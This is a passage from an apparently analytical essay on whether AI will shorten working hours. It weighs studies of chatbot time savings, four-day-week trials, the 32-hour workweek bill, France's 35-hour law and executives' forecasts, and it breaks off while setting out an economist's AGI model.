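The results for heavy users are stronger evidence. Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on working hours even among people who used chatbots daily or reported large gains. At workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, provided a chatbot and offered training, 19% of workers reported saving more than an hour a day. That is at least five hours a week, or about 13% of the standard Danish workweek.

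When asked what they did with the time they saved, 85% of chatbot users said they spent it on other tasks. About 30% spent more time on the task AI had sped up, and fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure. Some people evidently did more than one of these, since the percentages total more than 100.

A randomized experiment at 66 large companies also found that AI saved time without much change to the rest of the week. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, studied 7,137 workers between September 2023 and October 2024. A random half got Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into programs such as Outlook, Teams and Word. The researchers, most of whom work for Microsoft, tracked what people did in those programs, so they did not rely on workers' memories.

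Before the experiment, the average worker spent 11.7 hours a week on email. Access to Copilot cut this by 1.3 hours, and by an estimated 3.6 hours for people who used it in at least half of the weeks. They still answered about as many email conversations as before. Neither time in meetings nor the number of documents people completed changed significantly.

Dillon and colleagues report no figure for total working hours, but they found that access to Copilot reduced the time people spent on email outside regular working hours by about 18 minutes a week, almost a quarter of the total saving on email. For regular users the reduction was about 50 minutes. Some people may therefore have gained a little free time in the evening, unless they filled it with other work. The rest of the saving fell within the normal workday and gave people longer stretches without email.

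### Does AI make people work longer?

In *AI and the Extended Workday*, Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025) found that people in occupations more exposed to AI worked longer hours. They used diaries, collected between 2004 and 2023, in which Americans recorded everything they had done the previous day. Because they did not know whether anyone in the survey used AI, they estimated each occupation's exposure by comparing descriptions of its tasks with the text of AI patents. After ChatGPT's release, weekly hours in an occupation at the 75th percentile of exposure rose by 3.75 relative to one at the 25th percentile. Over the whole period, people in the more exposed occupation worked 2.25 hours a week longer, or about half that when the researchers compared changes within occupations.

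An effect of 3.75 hours a week in the first year of ChatGPT is hard to believe. If half the people in the more exposed occupation used it and nobody in the less exposed one did, each user would have had to work 7.5 more hours a week to produce that average, unless ChatGPT also lengthened the week for non-users. Only 28% of American workers used generative AI at work by August 2024, according to the St. Louis Fed. The sample also includes some unemployed people, classified by their last job, so average hours in an occupation can rise because more of its members found work. Other changes in office jobs in 2023, as companies adjusted after the pandemic, could also have affected hours.

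*AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (Ranganathan and Ye, 2026), published in Harvard Business Review, offers more convincing evidence of how AI can lengthen the day, though from only one company. Ranganathan and Ye studied an American technology firm with about 200 employees from April to December 2025. They observed people on site two days a week and conducted about 40 interviews, according to Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?*. Counts reports for the University of California that employees worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and worked during more hours of the day, often without anyone asking them to.

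This is work intensification, which means more tasks, a faster pace or longer hours in the same job. A passage quoted by Willison (2026), in *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, describes employees writing code by hand while AI produced another version, running several AI agents at once, and returning to long-postponed tasks because AI could now do them in the background. The study therefore covers newer tools than the Danish records or the Copilot experiment, whose tools date from 2024 or earlier.

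These employees behaved much as Altman would expect. AI let them do more, and they found more that they wanted to do. But the article's summary also mentions mental fatigue and "unsustainable hours", which fits poorly with his prediction that people will secretly be happy. People who choose to work at a technology company may be unusually keen on new tools, so office clerks or nurses might react differently.

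### Do workers quietly keep the time?

Some workers probably finish early and don't tell their employer. The best evidence comes from *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026), a survey of 5,512 workers in South Korea conducted for the country's central bank in May and June 2025. People who had used generative AI in the previous week said it reduced their working time by an average of 3.8%. But the time they saved had almost no correlation with how much more they reported producing (0.008). Suh and Oh conclude that workers took the gain mainly as leisure on the job.

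Leisure seems to have taken up less of the saving than that, judging by their own figures. Among users, the share of work time spent on breaks and other leisure rose by 1.3 percentage points, or about half an hour in a 40-hour week, while a saving of 3.8% would be up to an hour and a half. People also have trouble judging their own output. More than a third of users said they produced *less* after they started using AI, and if many of these answers were little better than guesses, that alone would push the correlation toward zero. Still, an extra half hour of rest a week is a benefit, even if the workday is no shorter.

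*AI Has Already Broken the 8-Hour Workday* (Kurtuy, 2026), written for the résumé website Novorésumé, reports a more dramatic figure. In its survey of 1,000 full-time American workers, 47% of those who used AI said they finished faster and spent the extra time on personal activities while still on the clock. But 86% of respondents used AI at work, far more than in Gallup's survey, so they were probably not typical workers.

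ActivTrak, which sells software for monitoring employees' computer activity, found that AI users logged 17 more minutes of productive time a day than non-users. Yet among AI users, those who had built it into their whole workflow had a workday 19 minutes shorter than those who used it for individual tasks. ActivTrak treats this as evidence that thorough use of AI prevents overwork. But the two groups may have different jobs, or efficient people may both finish earlier and make better use of AI.

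### Why the studies disagree

The studies seem to disagree partly because they measure different things. The table shows what each kind of measurement would record if AI saved a salaried employee two hours a week, depending on how she used that time.

| What she does with the two hours | Survey of time savings | Payroll records | Activity tracking or time diary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves early without telling anyone | 2 hours saved | No change | 2 hours less work |
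| Rests at her desk | 2 hours saved | No change | Up to 2 hours less |
| Does other work | 2 hours saved | No change | No change |
| Does other work, plus an extra hour in the evening | 2 hours saved | No change | 1 hour more |
| Agrees on a shorter week with her employer | 2 hours saved | 2 hours less | 2 hours less |

The survey answers are the same in every case, so they can't show whether anyone's week got shorter. Payroll hours for salaried staff usually match contracted hours and change only in the last case. The Danish results are therefore compatible with both the longer days Ranganathan and Ye observed and the extra breaks in South Korea.

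Payroll records deserve the most weight in judging whether employers have shortened the workweek, because they cover thousands of people and do not depend on anyone's opinion of AI. Humlum and Vestergaard raise the possibility that workers overestimate how much AI helps them, and it is especially hard to guess how long last week's work would have taken without it.

Activity tracking is better for finding unpaid evening work or early finishes, but it misses anything people do away from their computers. Dillon and colleagues tracked computer use, as ActivTrak did, but they chose at random which workers got Copilot, so their results are much better evidence of the changes AI caused.

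The Danish and South Korean findings on breaks seem to conflict. Fewer than 10% of Danish users said they took more breaks, while Suh and Oh think most of the time saved went to leisure. The Danes answered a direct question, and some may not have wanted to admit to slacking off in a survey from the national statistics office. Suh and Oh inferred leisure from several other answers, each of which may be wrong. Workers everywhere most likely take some of the saved time as leisure but spend more of it working.

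### Why saved time fills up again

Two hours saved a week is 24 minutes a day, usually in small pieces. An employee who saves ten minutes on a report and five on an email can't leave at three if she has a meeting at four. In the Copilot experiment, people changed what they could change alone, such as email, while meetings stayed the same. The typical worker with Copilot had only one close coworker who also had it, so teams had little reason to reorganize their schedules. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a companion paper by Dillon, Jaffe, Sida Peng and Alexia Cambon, suggests that if AI makes meetings more effective, people may move more work into them.

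AI also creates work. Among Danish chatbot users, 8% took on entirely new tasks because of AI when their employer did not promote its use, compared with about 17% when their employer did. About 35% of the new AI-related work involved checking output or dealing with ethics and compliance, and 26% involved fitting AI into the workplace. Some of this work should shrink once the tools are in place, though checking may not.

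Other people's use of AI can also take up time. Among Danish teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% reported new work because of AI, mostly monitoring and responding to their students' use of it.

Checking probably explains only part of the problem. In Epoch AI's survey, workers used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits, and had to redo or heavily rework only 5%. They still had to read the outputs, but for most tasks that should take less time than doing the work from scratch.

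Managers can fill the time AI saves by raising targets. The online shopping company Shopify has publicly made using AI a basic expectation of its staff, according to Humlum and Vestergaard. Leaders may also overestimate how much time their employees have gained. In Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity*, 21% of leaders said AI had an extremely positive effect on their productivity, compared with 13% of employees who don't manage anyone. A boss who saves five hours a week and assumes everyone else does too could set targets that staff can't meet in their usual hours.

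AI can also make it easier to check how hard people are working. Jiang and colleagues found that when many jobs moved online in 2020, hours rose more in occupations with greater exposure to AI monitoring tools. Workers will find it harder to keep any idle time if their employer can see it.

The way people earn money often discourages them from stopping early. Someone on $25 an hour loses $50 by going home two hours early. A freelancer who charges by the article can earn more by writing another one. At a law firm that requires 1,900 billable hours a year, an associate who drafts a contract in half the time has to find other work to bill. A salaried employee who leaves early may lose a promotion to someone who stays.

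Employers have a similar reason not to give the time back. Fortune (2026) quotes Mark Dixon, who runs the office-space company IWG and so benefits when people work in offices. Asked whether AI would bring a much shorter week, he replied, "Everyone is focused on productivity, so no time soon." He thinks companies can't afford to pay the same wages for fewer hours and can't pass the cost on to customers. But if AI saves those hours, a company that shortens its week gets the same work for the same wages as before. It is worse off only compared with what it could have gained by keeping hours unchanged, or compared with a competitor that does so.

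At home, people seem freer to keep the time AI saves them, because no manager assigns them another task when they plan a trip faster. *The largest productivity impact of AI may be happening at home*, Augmented Returns' account of research on household web browsing, links ChatGPT use to more leisure browsing.

### Who gets the gain?

Workers have received very little of the gain as pay. Futurism reports that in the 2025 version of the Danish study, only 3% to 7% of the productivity gains reached workers' earnings. On a salary of $4,000 a month, a 3% time saving is worth $120, so the worker would get about $4 to $8. The 2026 version found no effect on average pay. A small group of chatbot users did move to new occupations, often better-paid ones, and their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danish workers. But there were too few of them to raise the average, and people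 who change occupations may differ in other ways.

Few workers say AI has made them more likely to ask for a raise. In a survey described in the Boston Fed's *Workers’ Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, only 6% of the sample were optimistic workers, who thought AI had made them much more productive, and 14% of that group said they were more likely to ask for one.

Without higher pay, most AI users can't earn the same money in fewer hours, so there is no income effect to shorten their week. They have hardly had the chance to choose between more money and more time, so their full workweeks are weak evidence for Altman's view that people will always want more.

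If pay and hours both stay the same, the gain could go to employers as profit, to customers as better or cheaper products, or to workers as an easier day. Jiang and colleagues found that the link between AI exposure and long hours was strongest where a few employers dominated local hiring or where companies faced stiff competition for customers, which fits the gain going to employers or customers. But the gains may still be small across the economy. According to Fortune (2026), the Kansas City Fed found that a small set of industries accounted for most of the recent rise in American productivity.

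The Korean survey offers weak evidence that workers value saved time more than extra output. Suh and Oh asked people how AI had changed their job satisfaction, on a scale from −5 to 5. Saving 10% of their working time was associated with a rise of about 0.4 points, and producing 10% more with a rise of less than 0.1. People who like AI may exaggerate both the time it saves and how satisfied it makes them. Even so, if being busier and more productive made people happy, extra output should have been more strongly linked to satisfaction.

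### A company that gave the time back

In 2025 Convictional, a software startup with 12 employees, moved to a 32-hour, four-day week with no cut in pay. Its chief executive, Roger Kirkness, told Axios in *The four-day workweek gets a new booster* that AI was the reason. Employees now have Fridays off, except one person who is on call each week. Nick Wehner, an engineer there, was delighted and said he was amazed at how much faster he could work with AI.

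This resembles the efficiency dividend that OpenAI proposed a year later, but Kirkness argued for it differently. He said AI speeds up writing code without speeding up everything else. He told his staff that what matters now is mostly creativity, judgment and understanding customers, and said, "None of those things correlate with hours." He wanted people to be rested enough to think well. By that reasoning, a free Friday could improve the work even if AI had not saved a full eight hours.

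Axios published the story in the month of the change, too early to know whether output would fall. Convictional was also small enough to make the change easily. Kirkness could announce the new schedule to all 12 employees in one email, while a large company would have to coordinate many teams and keep answering customers on Fridays.

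## Could employers or lawmakers shorten the week anyway?

A few hundred employers have shortened the week without cutting pay. Most of those that joined organized trials kept the new schedule, and their staff reported feeling better. It is less certain that the firms produced as much as before, and most were small and had volunteered. Lawmakers can also shorten the week, as France did in 2000, but a law also covers employers that would not have volunteered.

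### The largest study

The largest study of the four-day week so far, by Wen Fan, Juliet Schor and colleagues, appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in July 2025. Scientific American's *The Biggest Trial Yet Confirms Four-Day Workweek Makes Employees Happier* reports that it covered 2,896 employees at 141 organizations in Australia, New Zealand, the United States, Canada, Ireland and the United Kingdom. Each organization spent about eight weeks reorganizing its work, for instance by dropping unnecessary meetings, then cut hours for six months at full pay. The usual target is "100–80–100", which *Assessing health, wellbeing, and working life impacts of a 4-day week* explains as 100% of the work in 80% of the time for 100% of the pay.

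Six months after the change, employees reported less burnout, more job satisfaction, and better mental and physical health than they had two weeks before it. Fan had wondered whether squeezing the same work into less time would make people more stressed, but their stress fell. Well-being was still high 12 months after the start, and more than 90% of the organizations kept the four-day week. Dolan (2025), in *Large-scale trial finds four-day workweek improves employee well-being and physical health*, attributes most of the benefit to better sleep and a stronger sense of being able to do the job well.

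The researchers also surveyed workers whose employers kept a normal schedule. People on the four-day week improved compared with both these workers and their own earlier answers, according to Gizmodo's *New Study Bolsters Public Health Case for a Four-Day Work Week*. That comparison matters because burnout scores go up and down for many reasons, and close to half of the employees might have scored a little lower the second time even if nothing had changed. But the comparison firms were a poor match. All were in the United States, and a disproportionate number were nonprofits and social services, New Atlas reports.

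*Workers Should Benefit from New Technology and Increased Productivity* (2024), the record of a US Senate HELP Committee hearing in March 2024, includes Schor's testimony that some employees in the trials cut their week by less than eight hours. Those who cut their hours the most also improved the most. This suggests that the shorter hours themselves helped, and not just the excitement of being in a trial. It is not proof, because good planning by managers may have both given people more time off and made them happier at work.

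Participants were no more likely than before to have a second job, according to NJFAC's *Book Review* (2025), a review of Schor's book about the trials. If people always want more, as Altman believes, one might have expected some participants to work for another employer on their free day.

### The British trial

The best-documented trial ran in Britain from June to December 2022. *The Results Are In* (Lewis, Stronge and colleagues, 2023) covers 61 organizations with about 2,900 workers. Two-thirds of the organizations had 25 employees or fewer, and marketing agencies and professional services were the largest groups. Schor's team also handled this trial's survey data, so it probably overlaps with the larger study and is not independent evidence.

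The organizers required full pay and a "meaningful" cut in hours but left the details to each employer. A video game studio closed on Fridays. A restaurant kept longer hours in summer and shorter hours in winter, so its staff averaged 32 hours a week over the year. At a few companies, staff could lose the day off if they missed performance targets.

Average weekly hours fell only from 38 to 34, because some companies made smaller cuts and some people still worked on their day off. That is a cut of about 10%, roughly half the cut from 40 hours to 32. If the staff produced as much as before, their output per hour rose by about 12%. A full four-day week would require a 25% rise.

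By the end, 71% of employees had lower burnout scores and 39% were less stressed. When asked how much money it would take for them to return to five days, 15% said no amount would. Of the 61 organizations, 56 continued the policy. A year later at least 54 still had it, and at least 31 had made it permanent, according to Autonomy's *Making It Stick* (2024). Autonomy is a research organization that helped run the trial and advises employers on shorter hours. Nine other companies had signed up but never started, often because they felt unprepared. Including them, at least 54 of the original 70, or 77%, were on a four-day week a year later.

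### Did revenue rise by 1.4%, 8% or 35%?

People quote very different revenue figures from four-day-week trials, partly because there were two trials in 2022 and each produced two figures. The nonprofit 4 Day Week Global reported on 33 businesses, mostly in the United States and Ireland, before the results of the British trial came out. Schawbel gives the revenue figures for those 33 businesses, and Lewis and colleagues give the British ones.

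| Trial | Change during the trial | Change from an earlier comparable period |
|---|---|---|
| 33 businesses, about 900 workers | +8% | +38% |
| 61 British organizations, about 2,900 workers | +1.4% (23 firms) | +35% (24 other firms) |

The 8% figure therefore comes from the earlier trial, although news reports sometimes attribute it to the British one. Oxford Saïd's *Companies trialing four-day week report substantial revenue increase* described the earlier results while the British trial was still running.

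Neither British figure is good evidence about the effect of shorter hours. A rise of 1.4% over the trial is close to no change. British prices were rising by about 10% a year, so if the firms reported revenue in pounds without adjusting for inflation, they may have sold slightly less. The 35% figure compares the trial mostly with the second half of 2021, when many businesses were still recovering from the pandemic. It may also be high because fast-growing firms are keener to try a four-day week. Closing on Fridays could not plausibly increase a firm's sales by a third, but supporters still use the number. *Thirty-Two Hour Workweek Act*, a fact sheet from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office for his 2024 bill, includes it without mentioning that it came from 24 firms.

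Resignations fell from 2 to 0.8 per 100 employees, and absences fell too. These changes could help employers a good deal, but Lewis and colleagues warn that they were not statistically significant. Some of the benefit might also disappear if every employer offered a four-day week, because some workers may stay at a firm only while no other firm nearby gives Fridays off.

### Microsoft Japan's 40%

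People also often cite the 40% rise in productivity that Microsoft reported in Japan, where it closed its offices every Friday in August 2019. The test involved 2,300 employees and lasted five weeks, according to *Examining workweek variations in computer usage patterns*. Microsoft measured productivity as sales per employee and compared it with August of the previous year.

Sales in a single month are a poor measure of how much work people did. A team may sign a contract in August after working on it since spring, and a popular new product would raise sales regardless of how many hours people worked. Liberty Vittert, a data scientist who testified against a 32-hour week at the Senate hearing, added that August is a slow month.

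Microsoft also limited meetings to 30 minutes and five people, which it could have done without giving anyone Fridays off. The 23% fall in electricity costs that Schawbel reports is easier to explain, because the offices were closed for one working day in five.

### What would a randomized trial add?

All the trials relied on employers who volunteered. An employer who expects the four-day week to fail is unlikely to try it, so a success rate of 90% among volunteers does not mean that 90% of all employers would succeed. The employees reported their own well-being, and they may have exaggerated the benefits to keep their day off. Fan and colleagues did not analyze company-wide output. The British researchers left productivity out of their common measures because the organizations recorded it in different ways. Instead, they asked managers to rate the effect on a scale from 0 to 10, and the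 average rating was 7.5.

Most companies kept the policy, which is better evidence because a firm losing money on it would have a strong reason to stop. But managers may also keep the policy because taking back a free day would anger their staff, and they might accept a small loss of output for years to avoid that.

Fan and colleagues want researchers to run randomized trials. Researchers could recruit 100 firms that want a four-day week and draw lots to decide which 50 start in January and which 50 start a year later. Because only chance would separate the two groups, a large difference in burnout or revenue would probably come from the shorter week rather than the economy or unusually good managers. A third group could cut its meetings but keep working five days. If its output rose just as much, the free day would not explain the gain in productivity.

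Schor's team could not run a randomized trial, NJFAC reports, because it would have needed companies that were willing to shorten the week but would agree not to. Even a randomized trial would include only volunteers, and it might miss small effects on revenue. If revenue growth typically varied by 20 percentage points between firms, a trial with 50 firms in each group could reliably detect only differences of about 11 points or more. Detecting a two-point difference would take about 1,600 firms in each group. Researchers could use fewer firms if they counted output directly, such as insurance claims processed or customers served. OpenAI's proposed trials would require such counts because they would hold output constant.

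A new European project, Four4All, will fill some of these gaps. The University of Salford leads it with €3.4 million from the EU, and it has data on about 390 small and medium-sized firms and 12,000 workers, according to Seminal's *Could a four-day week work for everyone?*. The team plans to study long-term adopters, a multinational manufacturer and a union campaign, and to conduct the first systematic study of workplace safety under shorter hours. It will also study failed experiments, which would be especially useful because few published cases are failures. The published plans do not mention a randomized trial.

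### The 32-hour bill

On September 8, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Mark Takano reintroduced the Thirty-Two Hour Workweek Act. The bill would amend the 1938 law that made 40 hours the standard American workweek. Sanders wants working families to get the financial gains from AI, "not just a handful of billionaires and corporate CEOs", according to his office's *Sanders, Takano Reintroduce Bill to Move Toward 32-Hour Workweek*.

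*Bernie Sanders says if AI is coming for workers, it should bring* (Sataua, 2026) describes a bill that would lower the threshold for overtime pay from 40 hours a week to 32, in steps over the four years after it became law. Employers would also owe time and a half after eight hours in a day and double pay after 12. They could still schedule longer weeks, but they could not cut anyone's weekly pay or benefits because of the change.

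The table uses the example of someone who earns $25 an hour and works 40 hours a week. It shows what their employer would pay once the threshold reached 32 hours, assuming that overtime is based on the new, higher hourly rate.

| | Hours | Weekly pay | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 40 | $1,000 | $25.00 |
| Employer shortens the week | 32 | $1,000 | $31.25 |
| Employer keeps the old week | 40 | $1,375 | $34.38 |

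The bill covers only "nonexempt" employees (Office of Rep. Mark Takano, *Rep. Takano, Sen. Sanders Reintroduce 32 Hour Workweek Act*, 2026). Many salaried managers and professionals, including law-firm associates, are exempt from overtime rules. Many of the office workers who use AI most would therefore get no new right to a shorter week, while the bill would cover cashiers and warehouse workers, whose jobs a chatbot may not speed up at all.

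The bill is unlikely to pass soon. The House referred it to the Committee on Education and Workforce on the day Takano introduced it, and FastDemocracy's *HR 10323* (2026) listed no further action at the time. Takano's 2021 version never came to a vote, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders to Introduce Bill Shortening Workweek to Four Days*. Sanders introduced a Senate version in 2024, when he chaired the committee that received it, but he is now its senior minority member. Several large unions support the bill, as does the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation. Some state lawmakers are taking smaller steps. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Creating a Special Legislative Commission* (2026), for example, is a proposal by six or more representatives to study a 32-hour week.

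### Would employers be able to afford it?

At the 2024 hearing, Senator Bill Cassidy, the committee's senior Republican, objected that the bill would raise hourly labor costs by at least 25%. He predicted that employers would move jobs abroad, replace workers with machines or raise prices. Roger King, who represented the personnel chiefs of large companies, made a similar argument about prices, saying that if workers could not do 40 hours' work in 32, someone would have to pay for the difference.

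Supporters reply that people work better when they are rested. Schor told the senators that productivity per hour would probably rise, as workers and managers had reported in the trials. The four-year phase-in would also give employers time to adjust. But output per hour would have to grow by about 5.7% a year to offset the whole 25% in four years. At 2% a year, it would grow by only 8%, which would offset about a third of the cost.

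Vittert argued that firms in the trials had found time by cutting meetings and coffee breaks, but that more than 70% of American jobs involve working with one's hands. Jon Leland, an executive at the crowdfunding company Kickstarter who campaigns for a four-day week, offered counterexamples. Advanced RV, an Ohio motor-home builder, moved to four days and kept up its output. The police in Golden, Colorado, moved to a 32-hour week and reported faster response times and $115,000 less in overtime spending.

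These cases show that a shorter week is possible in some manual and emergency work, but supporters choose successful examples. A shorter week is hardest to arrange in jobs where someone has to be present. A hospital ward that needs one nurse at all times has 168 hours a week to cover. That takes 4.2 nurses on 40-hour weeks or 5.25 on 32-hour weeks, even if the shorter week leaves them better rested. Schor pointed out that Temple University Hospital gave its nurse leaders a four-day week and that none of them then left voluntarily. Better retention would help a hospital that is short of staff, but nurse leaders are managers, whose work is easier to rearrange than a night shift.

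Cassidy also worried about restaurants and other small businesses with thin profits. Schor replied that 78% of the American firms in her trials had 50 employees or fewer. That shows that small firms can shorten the week, but not that a struggling restaurant can. Cassidy did not object to employers shortening the week by choice, which the law already allows.

AI will also affect jobs unevenly. In MustRead's *32 tunnin työviikko?* (2026), the Finnish economist Roger Wessman argues that shortening everyone's hours would therefore do little to help workers adjust. If AI does half of all translation but no nursing, a shorter week for nurses creates vacancies that translators can't fill. Sanders's fact sheet cites an estimate that AI could let 35 million Americans, or 28% of the workforce, move to a four-day week within a decade. Even if that is right, the bill would take full effect after four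 years, before AI had made a four-day week possible for the other 72%.

Both sides used weak foreign examples. Sanders cited Belgium's four-day week, but Cassidy correctly replied that it only compresses the same hours into fewer days. Cassidy and Vittert then wrongly said that Japan had cut its week from 46 hours to 30 between 1988 and 1996 and lost 20% of its output. Japan's legal week fell to 40 hours, and its economy was larger in 1996 than in 1988.

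### What happened in France

France has gone further than most rich countries in shortening the week by law. It cut the legal week from 39 hours to 35, starting in 2000 for firms with more than 20 employees and in 2002 for smaller ones. As in the American bill, the new figure was a threshold for overtime, not a maximum.

Actual hours fell less than you might expect from the law. French full-time employees still usually work about 39 hours a week. Many work overtime, and many managers have contracts that limit their days per year instead of their hours per week. Like the Germans with their long vacations, a lot of French employees took their extra free time as whole days off spread over the year.

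Most French employees kept their monthly pay, so someone who actually went from 39 hours to 35 earned about 11% more per hour. The government cut payroll taxes to cover part of the cost. Many firms also held back later raises, so workers bore some of the cost themselves, though less visibly than through a pay cut.

The French government hoped that firms would hire more people to do the remaining work. Its labor ministry credited the reform with about 350,000 jobs, but the payroll tax cuts and a strong economy would have created some of them anyway. The economists Matthieu Chemin and Etienne Wasmer compared most of France with Alsace-Moselle, where firms could count two extra local holidays toward the reduction and so cut hours by less. Employment grew no faster in the rest of the country.

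Marcello Estevão and Filipa Sá compared large firms with small ones, which had two more years to adjust. They also found no significant effect on total employment, but some workers in large firms who, like Carla in the earlier example, wanted more hours took second jobs or moved to small firms, where they could work longer. They concluded that the law had prevented a significant number of people from working the hours they wanted.

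Vittert told the senators that French workers were no happier seven years after the change. In her written statement, she claimed that the law made them less happy, but the statement does not name a study for either claim.

The French law neither created the jobs its supporters promised nor destroyed jobs on the scale Cassidy predicted for America. But France cut the legal week by only four hours and gave employers money to help with the cost. The American bill would cut it by eight hours, and neither Sataua nor Sanders's fact sheet mentions any such payment.

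### Did 86% of Icelanders get a shorter week?

Supporters of shorter hours often say that 86% of Iceland's workforce now work reduced hours or have gained the right to do so. Schawbel credits this to "one of the most successful trials ever documented". The 86% includes people who could ask to work less but may not have done so.

The cuts also fell well short of a four-day week. *Exploring the health and well-being benefits of reduced working hours*, a review of earlier studies, reports that about 2,500 public employees went from 40 hours a week to 35 or 36 in the trials between 2015 and 2020. Most kept working five days. They reported less stress and a better balance between work and family. The trials covered about 1% of the workforce, and the later agreements that gave shorter hours to everyone else were often less generous. Vittert said that large groups of workers had their week shortened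 by 18 minutes.

The 86% figure doesn't show how much the average Icelandic workweek fell. The drop would have been about a quarter of an hour if all 86% had their week cut by 18 minutes, and almost three and a half hours if they had all received the four-hour cut from the trials.

The Icelandic government also spent almost $30 million a year on extra hospital staff because of the shorter hours, according to Vittert. That is roughly $80 for each person in Iceland. Taxpayers might think better-rested nurses are worth the money, but supporters of the four-day week sometimes wrongly imply that the change cost nothing.

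### Does a shorter week need a decision?

The trials show that a somewhat shorter week was possible for many firms without much help from AI. The British trial began five months before ChatGPT came out. Its participants freed up the time by cutting unnecessary meetings and other wasted hours, which they could presumably have done years earlier. They changed because their managers decided to, and because they had two months to prepare and other firms to learn from.

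Kickstarter's executives proposed a four-day week while negotiating a first contract with the staff union, and the two sides agreed on a trial. In six months the average employee's week fell by nine hours, while the company went from meeting 62% of its goals to meeting 95%. These are the company's own figures, and it may have set easier goals. But it kept the policy for at least two years, and very few employees left.

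So far other employers have not followed in large numbers. Boston College's *Pruning the Workweek* counts only 245 companies in Schor's trials. If a four-day week costs nothing and makes it easier to keep staff, competitors should be copying it quickly. Perhaps most managers are too cautious, or perhaps the firms that volunteered had more wasted time to cut than others. A randomized trial could help decide between these explanations.

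Workers have not won a shorter week just by asking for it, either. In 1955 Walter Reuther, then the leader of the United Auto Workers, told the Senate that automation could make a four-day week possible within a very few years. The union called for a 32-hour week in its 2023 strike and did not get it.

This evidence supports Altman's first claim insofar as it suggests that technology alone is unlikely to shorten the week, but it gives less support to his explanation. Most people in the trials were glad to have the extra day off, and Schor reports that 95% of the American and Canadian participants wanted to keep it. They had been working five days because their employers had set the week at that length. AI could make a four-day week cheaper for employers, but they or their governments would still have to choose it.

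## Would far more capable AI change the answer?

It could. Working hours fell slowly in the past, when the economy needed people for almost everything and workers' pay rose with their productivity. AI that outperforms people at nearly all work could end both conditions. The length of the workweek would then depend on whether anyone still pays for human work and who gets the income from the machines.

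### What do other executives predict?

Altman was describing what he called a "post-superintelligence world", according to Hola. Several other well-known executives expect much shorter weeks, though their forecasts are often vaguer than the headlines about them. Jamie Dimon expects AI to bring a week of three and a half or four days within a few decades, Schawbel reports, and the investor Anthony Scaramucci expects three or four days within our lifetimes.

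Bill Gates has speculated about a two- or three-day week, though headlines credit him with predicting a two-day one. In November 2023 he said that a society in which "you only have to work three days a week" would be "probably OK", according to Fortune (2023). In early 2025 he asked on *The Tonight Show*, "Should we, you know, just work like 2 or 3 days a week?" Fortune (2025) reported this as a forecast of a two-day week in less than a decade, but in the longer quotation in IFLScience, Gates was wondering aloud about a future he called "a little bit unknown". He was more definite when the host, Jimmy Fallon, asked whether we would still need humans, replying, "Not for most things."

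By August 2026, the same prospect worried Gates. In *AI and the crucial decisions that lie ahead, according to Bill Gates* (Gates, 2026), he asks how an economy built around jobs can function if fewer people work, or if many work fewer hours.

Elon Musk has gone further, telling Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, in 2023 that AI would eventually replace all human jobs because it could "do everything", TechSpot reports. No work would then need to be done by a person, but for people without savings, work would be optional only if they had some other income. The American economist Dean Baker, in *The GOP Wants to Put Workers Under AI's Thumb*, notes that Musk supposedly favors a "universal high income" but has fought to keep Tesla's workers from forming a union.

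Most of these forecasters have money at stake. Altman and Musk both run companies that sell AI, yet they make nearly opposite predictions about work, so commercial interest doesn't determine which forecast someone makes. It may help explain why both expect AI to become extraordinarily capable, since their investors are paying for that future. Altman's forecast also suits OpenAI because a public that expects "lots of great jobs" has less reason to tax or restrict AI. Gates told GeekWire that people inside AI companies who admit to the downsides are told they are hurting the company's PR while it tries to raise "trillions of dollars".

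Dimon's bank is a large employer and could shorten its own staff's week without waiting a few decades. Gates made his fortune at Microsoft, which also sells AI. But he now wants to tax AI and robots, which probably makes his warnings more credible.

### Why would anyone still pay a person?

Altman can be right about paid work only if someone keeps paying people, either for work that AI can also do or for work that customers value because a person does it. Employers might keep paying people for work that AI can also do if people cost less than the computers that would replace them. Altman's example of people cooking for each other long after robots cook well is work that is valued because a person does it.

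Most cooking for each other is unpaid, though. In a paid version, restaurant diners would pay $60 for a chef's meal when a robot's equally good one costs $15. The chef has a job as long as enough diners are willing and able to pay the extra $45. If most of those diners have lost their own jobs to AI, they would need some other income.

Gates has a similar idea. On *The Tonight Show* he named baseball as something people would decide to keep for themselves, according to Laptop Mag's *Bill Gates says humans will not be needed for "most things"*. He now calls such work "Human Reserved" and says "we'll set aside certain things for only people to do" (The National, 2026). For example, he thinks a robot could tell a patient that they have an incurable disease, but shouldn't. Altman expects people's tastes to preserve human work, whereas Gates thinks society may have to keep machines out of some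 jobs deliberately, much as it keeps buildings out of a nature reserve. Gates says he doesn't know who would choose the jobs or how to stop companies from cheating.

GeekWire reports that Gates has used the chatbot Claude to think through ways of reserving up to 40% of work for people, with shorter workdays and earlier retirement to spread it among more of them. If people kept 40% of today's hours and shared them equally, a 40-hour week would become 16 hours, or two eight-hour days, which is close to the 15 hours Keynes predicted.

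### What would human work pay?

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo models an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning the knowledge of how to do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of computing power (compute). Restrepo discloses that he sits on an economic advisory council at Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI.

1. Either a person or a computer can do any task. If replacing an hour of someone's work takes 50 units of compute, that person saves the economy 50 units by doing the task.
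2. Some work is a *bottleneck*. Unless the amount of it keeps growing, its price soars and the economy stalls. Restrepo suggests producing energy, feeding people and advancing science as likely examples. Other work is *supplementary*, perhaps including hospitality, crafts and literature, and the economy can keep growing with a fixed amount of it.
3. Compute grows without limit, but the supply of human work does not. If only people did a bottleneck task, it would hold back everything else. The economy therefore ends up using compute for all bottleneck work, though people may keep some supplementary work for themselves.
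4. Total output becomes a sum. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, it is *Y* = *A* × (*Q* + *H*). Here *Q* is the economy's compute, *H* is the compute it would take to replace everyone's work, and *A* is the output from one unit of compute.
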